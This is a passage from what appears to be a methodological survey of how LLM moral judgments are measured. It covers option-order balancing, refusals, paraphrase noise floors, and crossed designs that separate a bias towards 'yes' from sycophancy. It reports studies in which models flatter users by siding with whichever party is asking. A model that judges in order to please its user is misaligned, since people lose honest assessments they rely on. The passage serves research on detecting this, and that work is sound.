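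Random balancing usually suits people better, since someone shown a dilemma in both orders may remember the first version. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes a typical human task, with the order of the two options randomised for each item. A study can randomise for people and balance completely for the model, as long as both averages give the two orders equal weight.

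Complete balancing becomes impractical with many options, because ten options can be printed in more than 3.6 million orders. A Latin square reduces this to ten orders, with each option appearing once in each position. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used this approach for 2,182 dilemmas about cultural conflict, each with ten answers. Across 17 models, there was still a modest bias towards the first position, but balancing kept it from favouring any one culture's answer.

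Correcting for the bias afterwards is a poor substitute for balancing the options. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), Option A always stood for the larger, younger or higher-status group. The researchers checked for bias by subtracting 0.05 or 0.10 from every share of "A" answers, and found that their results on the ranking of countries barely changed. But subtracting the same amount from every figure cannot change their order, except where some fall to zero, so the check was almost certain to succeed however strong the bias was.

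### Refusals and invalid answers

Takemoto discarded any response that did not clearly choose a case. That removed about 5% of answers for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter version gave almost no valid answers, so he left it out. Oh and Demberg had the same problem and pointed out that "I cannot choose between the two cases" is arguably a good response.

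Discarding these answers is harmless only if they would have split the same way as the rest. Suppose a model would spare the young in 50 of 100 dilemmas and the old in the other 50. It answers all 100 in the first version. In the second, it refuses 40 of the dilemmas in which it would have spared the old, leaving 50 answers for the young and 10 for the old. The young are spared in 50% of valid answers in the first version and 83% in the second. The average is 67%, which is 17 points too high even though the design is balanced.

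Keeping only the dilemmas answered in both versions makes matters worse, because it leaves 50 for the young and 10 for the old, or 83% for the young. A better approach is to report the refusal rate for each version and calculate limits for the model's overall figure, which is 50% if every refusal counts for the old and 70% if every refusal counts for the young. When the human figure lies between those limits, the data do not show which way the model differs from people.

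Pressing a model to answer can change its answers. To prevent refusals, Oh and Demberg told the models never to start a response with "I". With this instruction and lettered options, Llama 2 always chose "(B)", and 97% of its valid answers differed from its original answers.

A low refusal rate does not prove that a model has a view. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), models given Moral Machine dilemmas could pass the decision on, and did so in 68% to 100% of cases. Takemoto notes that many people also choose a neutral option in similar dilemmas when they have one. Offering that option only to people or only to the model would by itself create a difference between their answers, so both should have it.

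### When balancing leaves nothing behind

Survey research on models had already produced a warning about what might be left. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large official survey of the US population. They measured each model's pull towards the letter "A" as

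A-bias = P("A") − 1/*k*,

where *k* is the number of options and the probability is an average over different orders of the answers. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was particularly strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. It persisted when they moved the letter "A" to other positions, so it was at least partly a label effect.

They then averaged each model's answers over all possible option orders, or over a large sample of orders when there were too many. The averaged answers of base models, which have had no chat training, were close to an even split on every question. Instruction-tuned models departed more from an even split, but were still closer to it than to the census figures. GPT-4, whose answers were closest to people's, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

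Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same trend in opinion surveys, where models seemed closest to whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. Because a model with no opinions would have produced the same result, this also undermined earlier findings about whose opinions models represent.

The census questions are an extreme case, since a model has no sex or health insurance to report, whereas moral dilemmas give it something to judge. But the lesson about even splits also applies to the Moral Machine. A model that tossed a coin on balanced scenarios would have an AMCE of zero on every attribute. Its distance from people would be about 1.2, using the human values that bin Ahmad and Takemoto mention. They report the same distance for Claude 3 Opus and larger ones for several small models. Any score for closeness to people should therefore be reported alongside the score for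 a coin toss.

### Newer models

Oh and Demberg tested models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old. Later studies have not settled how much has changed, partly because some kept the older design. For example, bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the original study to 52 models, using the same "Case 1" and "Case 2" prompts and the earlier scenario method. They found that larger open models' judgments were closer to people's.

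In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) again follows the 2024 method and reports that a tenfold increase in model size reduces the distance from human preferences by about 21%. He interprets this as moral judgement improving with scale. If the scenarios still had the uneven labels, some of the apparent improvement could instead reflect a weaker preference for one label in larger models. Small models tend to have stronger label effects, and on uneven scenarios these effects move a model away from the human profile on several attributes. Repeating the analysis on balanced scenarios would show how much of the improvement comes from label effects.

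The most encouraging result comes from *ABHBench* (2026), a set of moral decision tasks in which most models showed no statistically significant order effect in any scenario. The exceptions were two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, which had significant effects in 9.6% and 8.9% of scenarios. A count of zero doesn't rule out order effects, because a test at the usual 5% level should flag a few scenarios by chance if the answers vary at all. Either the answers hardly varied, or there were too few per scenario to detect a modest effect.

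More capable models still show position effects on other tasks. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original machine-learning experiment and a copy with a planted flaw, and they often chose correctly in only one of the two orders. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects, yet when it was right in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time. It could find the flaw, but whether it did depended partly on which experiment came first.

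### Does the model have a ranking at all?

Even when averaged over both option orders, a model's answers can look more orderly than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of wrongs and asked which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care. The researchers presented all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders. They queried the models between January and April 2026 and read the probabilities of answering "1" and "2" directly, so they did not need repeated sampling.

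The study tested whether each model's choices were transitive. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it must also judge A worse than C for its choices to fit a single ranking. The most lenient version of the test required each choice to agree with a single ranking at least half the time, and 36 of the 60 sets of answers passed. At a 90% threshold, 8 passed.

Reversing the order of the pairs changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set from Grok, xAI's model, physical harm fell from the most serious violation to the second least serious. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, giving the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels. The count of 26 probably overstates how erratic the models are, because even a swap between two neighbouring principles counts as a change, and a small position effect can swap two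 that are nearly tied.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged over both orders and all six levels, as many researchers would. Four of the five models now had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people ranked them. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking did not appear in any of the individual sets. The agreement with people may partly reflect the materials, because human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts at every level.

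Averaging over orders is still the right way to estimate a model's stance on a particular pair. But the average cannot show whether the model would give the same verdict in both orders, which someone comparing the model with people also needs to know. Reporting the result for each order beside the average provides this information. A model that chooses X in 60% of calls in either order is different from one that chooses X in 95% of calls when it comes first and 25% when it comes second, although both average 60%.

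## Testing whether paraphrase, narration or instructions change the verdict

Researchers can't average over every way of telling a story, as they can over both orders of two options, because nobody can list them all. Any retelling may also contain a hint that a careful judge ought to notice. To test the wording, a researcher therefore first measures whether a rewording changes verdicts more often than would happen by chance, and then decides whether the model was wrong to change them.

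### Measuring the noise floor first

Identical prompts can produce different verdicts, so the researcher measures that noise floor first and then subtracts it:

1. Send the original prompt several times and record the model's most frequent verdict.
2. Send the original again, the same number of times. The share of new answers that depart from the usual verdict is the noise floor.
3. Send the reworded prompt and calculate the share of answers that depart from the usual verdict on the original.
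4. Subtract the noise floor. Only the excess counts as sensitivity to the wording.

If repeats depart from the usual verdict 4% of the time and rewordings 11% of the time, the sensitivity to rewording is 7 percentage points. A second batch of repeats is needed because the answers used to determine the usual verdict will agree with it more often than new answers would. If a model chooses between two verdicts at random with equal probability, three answers depart from their own majority 25% of the time on average, but a fourth answer departs from it 50% of the time.

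*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used a similar procedure on three models' decisions in clinical cases. The models departed from their majority decision in 3% of repeats and, on average, in less than 9% of paraphrases, however heavy the rewording. The difference was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of stability, since 9% would be three times the rate for repeats. When the study reversed the ethical content of the cases, the models' decisions flipped much more often. This is a useful control because a model whose decisions did not depend on the case would also be stable under paraphrase.

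Small tests of this kind provide little evidence. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten out of ten paraphrase pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 points either way.

### Eleven rewordings of 2,939 dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose forum posts from early 2025 to reduce the chance that they were in the models' training data. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each post, choosing one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is not enough information. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven altered versions of each post but did not act as a judge, in case it favoured its own writing.

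| Type of rewording | Change | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Remove a sentence | 7.9% |
| | Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| | Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Persuasion against the narrator | Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| | Other people blame the narrator | 11.6% |
| | Narrator admits having done it before | 12.1% |
| Persuasion for the narrator | Narrator denies doing wrong | 11.0% |
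| | Other people support the narrator | 9.1% |
| | The other party has done it before | 10.6% |
| Point of view | First person, without the forum's language | 21.3% |
| | Third person ("the main person") | 27.3% |

Two reviewers read 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. They agreed much less about unintended changes, which one reviewer found in 19 posts and the other in 8. Their answers matched on 75 posts, so only one post was flagged by both reviewers and 26 were flagged by at least one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as minor, such as shifts in tone, but a shift in tone can matter in a test of wording.

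Their noise floor is also not directly comparable with their flip rates. They count a post as unstable if any of three runs differs from the others, but they identify flips by comparing a single run with the usual verdict. If a model departs from its usual verdict 3% of the time, its three runs will differ on about 9% of posts. If the answers to each post vary between two verdicts, the comparable floor is between a third and two thirds of the published one. It is closer to two thirds when the instability is concentrated in posts where the model gives the two verdicts about equally often.

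| Model | Published floor | Comparable floor (estimate) | Surface edits | Persuasion | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

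On these estimates, surface edits themselves have a small effect, about 2 to 5 points on average. Noise alone could explain only DeepSeek's flip rate. The flip rates for GPT-4.1 and Claude exceed even the published floor.

The effect of point of view is much larger, at roughly 19 to 21 points, but it cannot all be attributed to the change of narration, because the retold posts also came with different instructions. For the original posts, the models chose between the forum's labels, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole". For the retold posts, they chose between labels such as "At_Fault" and "Main_At_Fault". The first-person version also replaced "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?", and someone can be at fault without being an asshole. To isolate the effect of narration, a researcher would have to use the new labels with the original posts too.

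### Changing the instructions and keeping the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested the instructions separately on 1,200 of their original and altered posts. On the unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when they asked for the explanation first, and 22.5% changed when they moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task before the user's text. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's, although each figure comes from only 100 posts.

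The paper concludes that the choice of instructions outweighs every other factor, but its 1,200-post sample differs too much from the full set to support this. The sample was selected so that GPT-4.1's first verdicts were split equally among the narrator, the other party, everyone and no one. In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable, with 8.9% flipping when the post was reworded. For "no one at fault", the paper gives a flip rate of 30.2% in one passage and 54.0% in another. Because the smaller sample has a larger share of unstable verdicts, it would produce more flips under any change, including a simple repeat. The published noise floor comes from the full set, so it doesn't account for this difference.

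Some of the effect must still be real, because GPT-4.1 gave identical verdicts in three runs on 96.1% of the original posts, which makes a 39% flip rate very unlikely to be noise. But the system-prompt version changed the wording of the instructions as well as their placement, defining the verdicts in shorter, slightly different words.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were barely more stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions on 69.2% of posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. The figure was 61.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and 58.6% for V3. The exception was OpenAI's o3-mini, at 78.4% against 58.9% for GPT-4.1, but those two models differ in more than reasoning.

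Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked for signs in the written reasoning that a model was checking its conclusion, for example by making the other side's case. Posts that prompted checking under all three sets of instructions got matching verdicts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for posts that never prompted it. Difficult posts probably lead to both checking and unstable verdicts, rather than checking causing the instability.

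### Why removing the verdict categories reduced blame

The most drastic version gave the models only the post, with no role, no verdict categories and no request to judge beyond whatever the narrator had asked. Another model then sorted the free-text replies into the five categories. The share of replies blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The starting figure is high because the sample contained unusually many posts in which GPT-4.1 blamed the narrator, but the fall is still large.

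Part of the 29-point fall came from replies that gave no verdict, which made up 21% of replies to the unaltered posts. Even if all of those replies would otherwise have blamed the narrator, about 8 points would remain unexplained.

One possible explanation is that the models judge most narrators leniently, but the forum's categories force them into harsher verdicts. If so, the free replies are closer to the models' judgments, and a comparison based on the forum's labels would make the models look more severe than they are.

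Sycophancy would produce the same fall. The judging instructions call the narrator the "original poster", a third party, whereas without them the narrator is the user. A model that favours its user would therefore judge the narrator less harshly when the instructions were removed.

The models may also have been doing a different task. A person who is asked for help with a quarrel can think that the asker behaved badly and still talk only about how to repair things. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva lean towards this explanation, describing the moral judge as a persona that the instructions bring out.

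Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because it changed the categories, the task and the narrator's relation to the model at once. Adding "Who, if anyone, is at fault?" to the bare post would restore the task without the categories. Telling the model that a stranger wrote the post would remove the model's reason to please the narrator.

Comparing models with a human benchmark also doesn't show which of the three explanations is correct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used 2,000 posts in which the forum's top comment blamed the narrator, so any reply clearing the narrator departs from the human verdict. This comparison measures how far a model is from the forum, but all three explanations predict a departure in the same direction.

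The coding adds another uncertainty. Two people sorted a sample of the free replies, chosen to include many ambiguous ones, and picked the same category 66.1% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57. When they only had to say whether the reply blamed the narrator at all, they agreed 88.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. (An appendix that excludes duplicate replies gives slightly higher figures for the five categories.)

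The model that sorted the replies agreed with the two people on only 47.5% and 55.9% of them. It put 40% under "no verdict", while the people put 15% to 19% there. Some of the missing blame may therefore be criticism that the model classified as neutral advice. Sorting errors may also account for some of the 55% of verdicts that changed when the instructions were removed. Whether a reply blamed the narrator at all is a safer measure, because the model agreed well with people on that question.

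### When a rewording adds moral information

A changed verdict is a fault only if there was no good reason for the change. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva recognise this by separating edits meant to preserve the dilemma from lines that add to it. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence of a habit, and a sensible judge would take it into account. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is also evidence, though weaker.

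In the individual examples, surface edits are harder to distinguish from changes in content. One surface edit removed a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. The post was about body image, so the sentence was relevant.

In another post, a man questions whether his girlfriend should drink caffeinated tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. At first, three of the four models said no one was at fault. The altered version replaced his closing question, "Am I the asshole for questioning her decision??", with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four now blamed him.

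The facts of the quarrel are the same, but the man no longer seems to doubt himself. In a similar edit, the rewriting model deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Remorse affects how people judge each other, so when a self-justifying rewrite increases blame, the missing remorse may explain some of the increase.

Even a change of tense can affect the verdict. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy on the same forum, notes that models seem more lenient when the narrator asks "Would I be the asshole?" about something they haven't done yet. This leniency may be justified, because the narrator can still drop the plan.

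By contrast, Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details known from moral psychology to shift human judgment. They began with 302 dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, breaks a moral rule. One variation spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages "your family". They tested 22 models and averaged over three forms of the question and both orders of the options, so the format effects described in the previous sections should largely cancel out.

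Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. People moved the same way in a survey of 132 participants on 20 of the dilemmas, but family ties had the largest effect on them (12.2 points), followed by emotional detail (10.5) and stated benefits (8.3). Most models responded most strongly to stated benefits. These differences are small, and the survey sample was mainly young and European. Turning on reasoning changed GPT-5.1's shifts by at most 1.5 points, though it reduced Qwen3-8B's response to stated benefits from 17.5 points to 11.6.

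A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the added details as people did. Sauter and Schirmer compared the responses using rank correlations between human and model shifts. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from zero, and most of theirs are lower. The study therefore has too few dilemmas to establish which models respond to the details as people do.

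Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant edits, so their results don't show how much an irrelevant clause would have shifted the models' judgments. Length alone cannot explain the result, since the family version is barely longer than the original and still shifted them. But a convincing test needs both morally relevant and irrelevant edits to the same dilemmas. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) suggests a clean way to add irrelevant material, by putting unrelated text before the dilemma and leaving the story unchanged.

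For borderline rewordings, the best available check is to also give both versions to people. If people and the model shift by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same, and the researcher does not have to decide whether the shift was justified, as they would if only the model shifted. People also respond to details that ought not to matter, so the human result does not settle whether a shift is justified. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had no human sample judge their altered posts, so their flip rates, like those for reversed polarity, cannot be counted as part of a gap between model and human judgments.

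### Why a flip rate alone does not reveal bias

Two models can have the same flip rate and very different effects on a comparison with people. Suppose that each model blames the narrator in 50 of 100 posts, as people do, and that a rewording flips 20 verdicts. In the first model, 10 flips go each way, so it still blames 50 narrators and the gap remains zero. In the second, all 20 flips clear the narrator. That model now blames 30, and a gap of 20 points has appeared. If *b* is the share of verdicts that flip towards blame and *c* the share that flip towards clearing the narrator,

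flip rate = *b* + *c*

change in the share blamed = *b* − *c*.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count the flips in each direction, so the second quantity can be estimated. The table counts "everyone at fault" as blaming the narrator and "no one at fault" as clearing them. Its flip rates also include changes between two verdicts that both blame or both clear the narrator.

| Change | Flip rate | Flips towards blame | Flips towards clearing | Change in share blamed |
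|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.5% | 239 | 490 | −0.7 points |
| Persuasion against the narrator | 11.4% | 1,931 | 601 | +3.8 points |
| Persuasion for the narrator | 10.2% | 1,404 | 938 | +1.3 points |
| Point of view | 24.3% | 1,852 | 1,254 | +2.5 points |
| No instructions | 55% | 100 | 775 | −14 points |

The counts for surface edits are the published total minus the counts for the other rewordings. They lean two to one towards clearing the narrator, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe them as largely symmetric. The counts are so small that they hardly change the average. The last row comes from the balanced sample, and its counts exclude replies with no verdict.

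Retelling a post from another point of view changed nearly a quarter of verdicts but moved the share of narrators blamed by only 2.5 points. These changes would matter a great deal to individual narrators but would barely affect a comparison of averages. Removing the instructions shifted the share by 14 points, which could create or hide a gap between models and people.

Small changes in grammar can also cause directional flips. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) had nine models label sentences as fair or unfair, with 27 linguistic variants of each sentence. Most of the models changed "unfair" to "fair" more readily than the reverse.

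A low flip rate doesn't prove that a model's judgment is sound, because a model that found every narrator blameless, however the story was worded, would never flip. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) therefore treats flips under reversed presentation as a measure of consistency, and tests separately whether the model sides with the narrator.

Flip rates also depend on how close a model was to a tie. A move from 52% to 48% in favour of an action counts as a flip, but a larger move from 95% to 55% does not. Sauter and Schirmer therefore report the flip rate with the average shift in percentage points and the share of dilemmas on which the model started between 40% and 60%. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 started with few near-ties but still flipped often when emotional detail or stated benefits were added to the dilemma, so indecision does not explain their flips well.

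## Telling a format artifact from sycophancy

Suppose the user adds to the deer prompt, "I think the friend should put it out of its misery. Do you agree?" A sycophantic model will answer "yes", but so will a model biased towards the word "yes". Both will also answer "yes" if the user instead says, "I think killing it would be wrong. Do you agree?" Reversing the user's opinion therefore cannot distinguish the two models, because "yes" agrees with the user in both versions.

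Conversely, a lean towards "no" can make a sycophantic model look independent, because it cancels some of the model's agreement with the user.

### Crossing the user's side with polarity

The remedy is to ask about the course of action rather than the user's opinion, and to vary the user's side and the question's polarity independently. In the deer case, cost–benefit reasoning favours killing the animal (the CBR course), while a rule against killing requires leaving it alone. The user favours one course or the other, and the question is either "Do you approve of killing it?" or "Do you oppose killing it?" The table gives invented probabilities that the model endorses the CBR course, P(CBR).

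| User's view | "Yes" means the CBR course | "Yes" means the rule |
|---|---|---|
| For the CBR course | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| For the rule | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The usual test, in which the user's view is always the "yes" answer, compares 0.80 with 0.30 and reports a sycophancy effect of 0.50. The crossing uses all four figures:

effect of the user's side = (0.80 + 0.60)/2 − (0.50 + 0.30)/2 = 0.30

effect of the word "yes" = (0.80 + 0.50)/2 − (0.60 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20

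So two fifths of the reported effect is unrelated to the user. A researcher who had always made the user's view the "no" answer would have compared 0.60 with 0.50 and reported an effect of only 0.10.

The 0.20 includes every effect associated with the word "yes", including its position in the phrase "yes or no" and any preference for the affirmative verdict itself, whatever word expresses it.

The calculation also assumes that the user's opinion shifts the model's answers equally whether agreeing takes a "yes" or a "no". The researcher can't test that assumption with the four figures and has to ask both questions again with no user opinion in the prompt. The two invented results below are both compatible with the table above.

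| No user view | "Yes" means the CBR course | "Yes" means the rule | What the user's opinion does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.65 | 0.45 | Moves the model 15 points, whichever word agrees |
| Second case | 0.60 | 0.50 | Moves it 20 points when "yes" agrees and 10 when "no" does |

In the second case, the word "yes" adds only 10 points when there is no user to agree with. The rest of its apparent effect arises because the model agrees with the user more readily when agreeing means answering "yes". A full test therefore needs six versions of each dilemma, or twelve if the researcher also swaps the printed order of "yes" and "no".

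### When "yes" passes for agreement

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found this confusion in real models. The study covers 106 models and 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take. It compares a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") with a tag question ("Luna is the better choice, right?"), which shows what answer the user wants. The tag effect is the change in how often the model says yes.

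The user asks about each option in turn, so a model's own preference for Luna over Willow cancels out. A constant lean towards "yes" also cancels out, because it raises agreement equally with and without the tag, but a lean that grows when the tag appears does not. To check for this, Parikh repeated the test on 102 models with the letters A and B in place of "yes" and "no", and alternated which letter meant "yes".

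| Model | Tag effect with "yes" and "no" | Tag effect with letters |
|---|---|---|
| MythoMax 13B | +32 points | +4 points |
| Phi-4 | +24 points | +6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +16 points | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | +16 points | −8 points |

These four models looked sycophantic when they answered "yes" or "no", but most or all of the effect disappeared when they answered with letters. By contrast, of the 49 models that clearly agreed less when the user added "right?", 48 still did so with letters.

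The letters remove the word "yes", but the model is still always asked to affirm the user's favourite. Asking "I've settled on Willow. Is Luna the better choice?" would test the missing case, where the user favours the other option. One of the study's largest effects appeared when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question. Agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh reports the letter test for the tag but not for this statement, so a greater readiness to say "yes" could account for part of the rise.

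The tag effect also depends heavily on the wording of the neutral question. On average, the tag lowered agreement by 7.1 points with the original wording, 1.4 points when the prompt named both options, and 17.0 points when the question was "Should I go with Luna?" Models said yes to that last question 71% of the time, since either option can be good enough, which left a lot of room for the tag to lower agreement. Depending on the baseline, the same models can therefore look strongly resistant to the user or almost indifferent.

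Parikh recommends comparing two cues in the same sentence, which doesn't require a neutral question. In the original wording, "maybe?" drew 27.3 points more agreement than "right?" But this comparison is also ambiguous, because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might Luna be better?", and a model can say yes to that for both cats without contradicting itself.

None of this measures moral judgment directly, and there was no human sample. A "no" may also be a refusal to choose. A person read 47 of the longer replies that began with "no" and found that 24 were refusals or some version of "it depends".

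*Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compares how sycophantically models respond to questions and statements. The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same content as a question, a plain statement, a belief ("I believe…") or a conviction ("I am convinced…"). They also varied whether the claim was affirmative or negative, and whether it was attributed to "I" or "the user". Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while the other forms scored 24 percentage points higher on average. Sycophancy rose with the certainty the user expressed and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

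This seems to contradict the finding that a confident tag draws less agreement than a tentative one, but the two studies measure different things. Parikh counted forced one-word answers, whereas UK AISI had two models grade free replies against a rubric. Sounding sure of a claim may also have a different effect from asking someone to confirm it.

UK AISI's design separates the user's certainty from the content of the claim, but it still confounds sycophancy with the task. A user who makes a statement isn't asking for a verdict, so a supportive reply may be a normal response. The choice of grader also affected scores much more than the topic did.

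A comparison of models with people that uses only neutral questions may reveal little of the sycophancy that appears when users state their views. Adding an instruction not to be sycophantic is also a weak safeguard, since it reduced the scores less than turning the user's statement into a question did.

### Clearing both sides of a quarrel

Another approach is to present a conflict from each party's side, with that party as the user. *ELEPHANT* did this with 1,591 posts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum in which the forum had judged the narrator not at fault and GPT-4o had judged the other person clearly at fault. GPT-4o then retold each story from the other person's side. Eleven models read the two versions separately and had to answer only "YTA" ("you're the asshole") or "NTA" ("not the asshole").

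On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and 68% for Llama 3 8B. *ELEPHANT* interprets this as models affirming whichever side the user takes.

The reversal does deal with one alternative explanation. A model might disagree with the forum about who was wrong, but if it consistently blamed one person in each quarrel, it would score zero. General leniency is harder to rule out. Suppose a model clears any narrator 70% of the time, independently in each version and regardless of the story. It will clear both in

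0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, or 49% of pairs.

The models in *ELEPHANT* may well have been siding with the user, but this arithmetic shows that a rate near 48% could have another cause. As in the uncrossed deer test, the same answer always favours the user, here "NTA", so a bias towards that label would raise the score. A bias towards the last option would too, because the instruction always put "NTA" second.

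The forced choice also leaves no way to answer that neither person did anything wrong, so a model that reaches that judgment has to answer "NTA" twice. This looks like a mistake when compared with the forum's verdicts, but it could reflect a more lenient standard that the model would apply to quarrels whoever was asking.

A control for these explanations is to have a third party, such as a neighbour who watched the quarrel, describe the same conflict and ask in separate prompts whether each person was at fault. Suppose a model clears both people in 48% of pairs when they speak for themselves and in 30% when the neighbour tells the story. If both versions contain the same facts, the 18-point difference would be due to people speaking for themselves. If the rates were equal, a desire to please the user would not explain the model's leniency.

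*ELEPHANT* includes something close to this control. The researchers rewrote the posts in the third person to see whether this would reduce sycophancy. The table shows how often three models cleared both sides under the forced choice, and how often they offered emotional validation to both sides in free replies.

| Model | Cleared both, first person | Cleared both, third person | Validated both, first person | Validated both, third person |
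|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

The verdicts barely changed, which suggests that most of the double clearing in these three models did not depend on the narrator being the user. Emotional validation fell sharply, but that is harder to interpret because a third-person story has no upset user for the model to comfort.

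The third-person version is still an imperfect control because it tells the story as one side saw it, and a selective account can make its narrator look reasonable no matter who retells it. A neutral observer's account would remove that advantage.

The rewriting instructions may also introduce errors. They told GPT-4o to change "Am I the asshole?" to "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" If GPT-4o did this literally, "NTA" still means that the original narrator is not at fault, so answering "NTA" to both versions is consistent. In most of the rewritten posts printed in the paper, the question is about the new narrator instead, so the error may be rare. Anyone reusing the pairs should check whom each question is about.

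The quality of the rewrites also matters. In a five-week audit of the benchmark, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Some of that drop may be a selection effect, if posts about simpler quarrels are easier to rewrite faithfully.

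Wang also tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3. Changes to the prompt indicated that some of the sycophancy was genuine, particularly when the model was already uncertain. Format effects also tend to be largest near a tie, so they are likely to occur on the same dilemmas as sycophancy.

### Reversing the direction of the cue

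A forced choice between two named options avoids the word "yes". In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of people they would prefer to save. They presented each choice in three versions, one with no cue, one with a cue favouring one group, and one with a matching cue favouring the other. They balanced the printed order of the groups within each version.

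They applied the same method to questions about age and wealth from BBQ, a test of social bias, and to everyday moral dilemmas from DailyDilemmas. Across five model families, the cues shifted choices by an average of 15.0 points on the life-saving task, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the prompts without a cue changed choices by only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

Researchers need to test cues in both directions, as one example shows. DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning turned on, normally saved six old people over five young ones. It saved the young in 5 of 8 runs after a cue favouring the young, and in 6 of 8 after a cue favouring the old. Both cues pushed the model towards the young, so a researcher who tested only the first would have mistaken the shift for compliance.

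Eight runs are very few, but such reversals also appeared among the statistically significant effects. On the life-saving task, 17.7% of those effects went against the cue, compared with 10.5% on BBQ. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, about three quarters did on both tasks. Only 0.2% did on DailyDilemmas, where each cue named a value rather than a group of people.

Asymmetry was common even where the model had shown no detectable preference at the start. On the life-saving task and BBQ, roughly 40% of those cases showed a significant difference between the two directions. Suppose a model chooses the young half the time with no cue, 70% of the time when the user favours the young, and 45% when the user favours the old. The rate differs by 25 points between the two directions, but a researcher who tested only one would report a shift of either 20 or 5 points.

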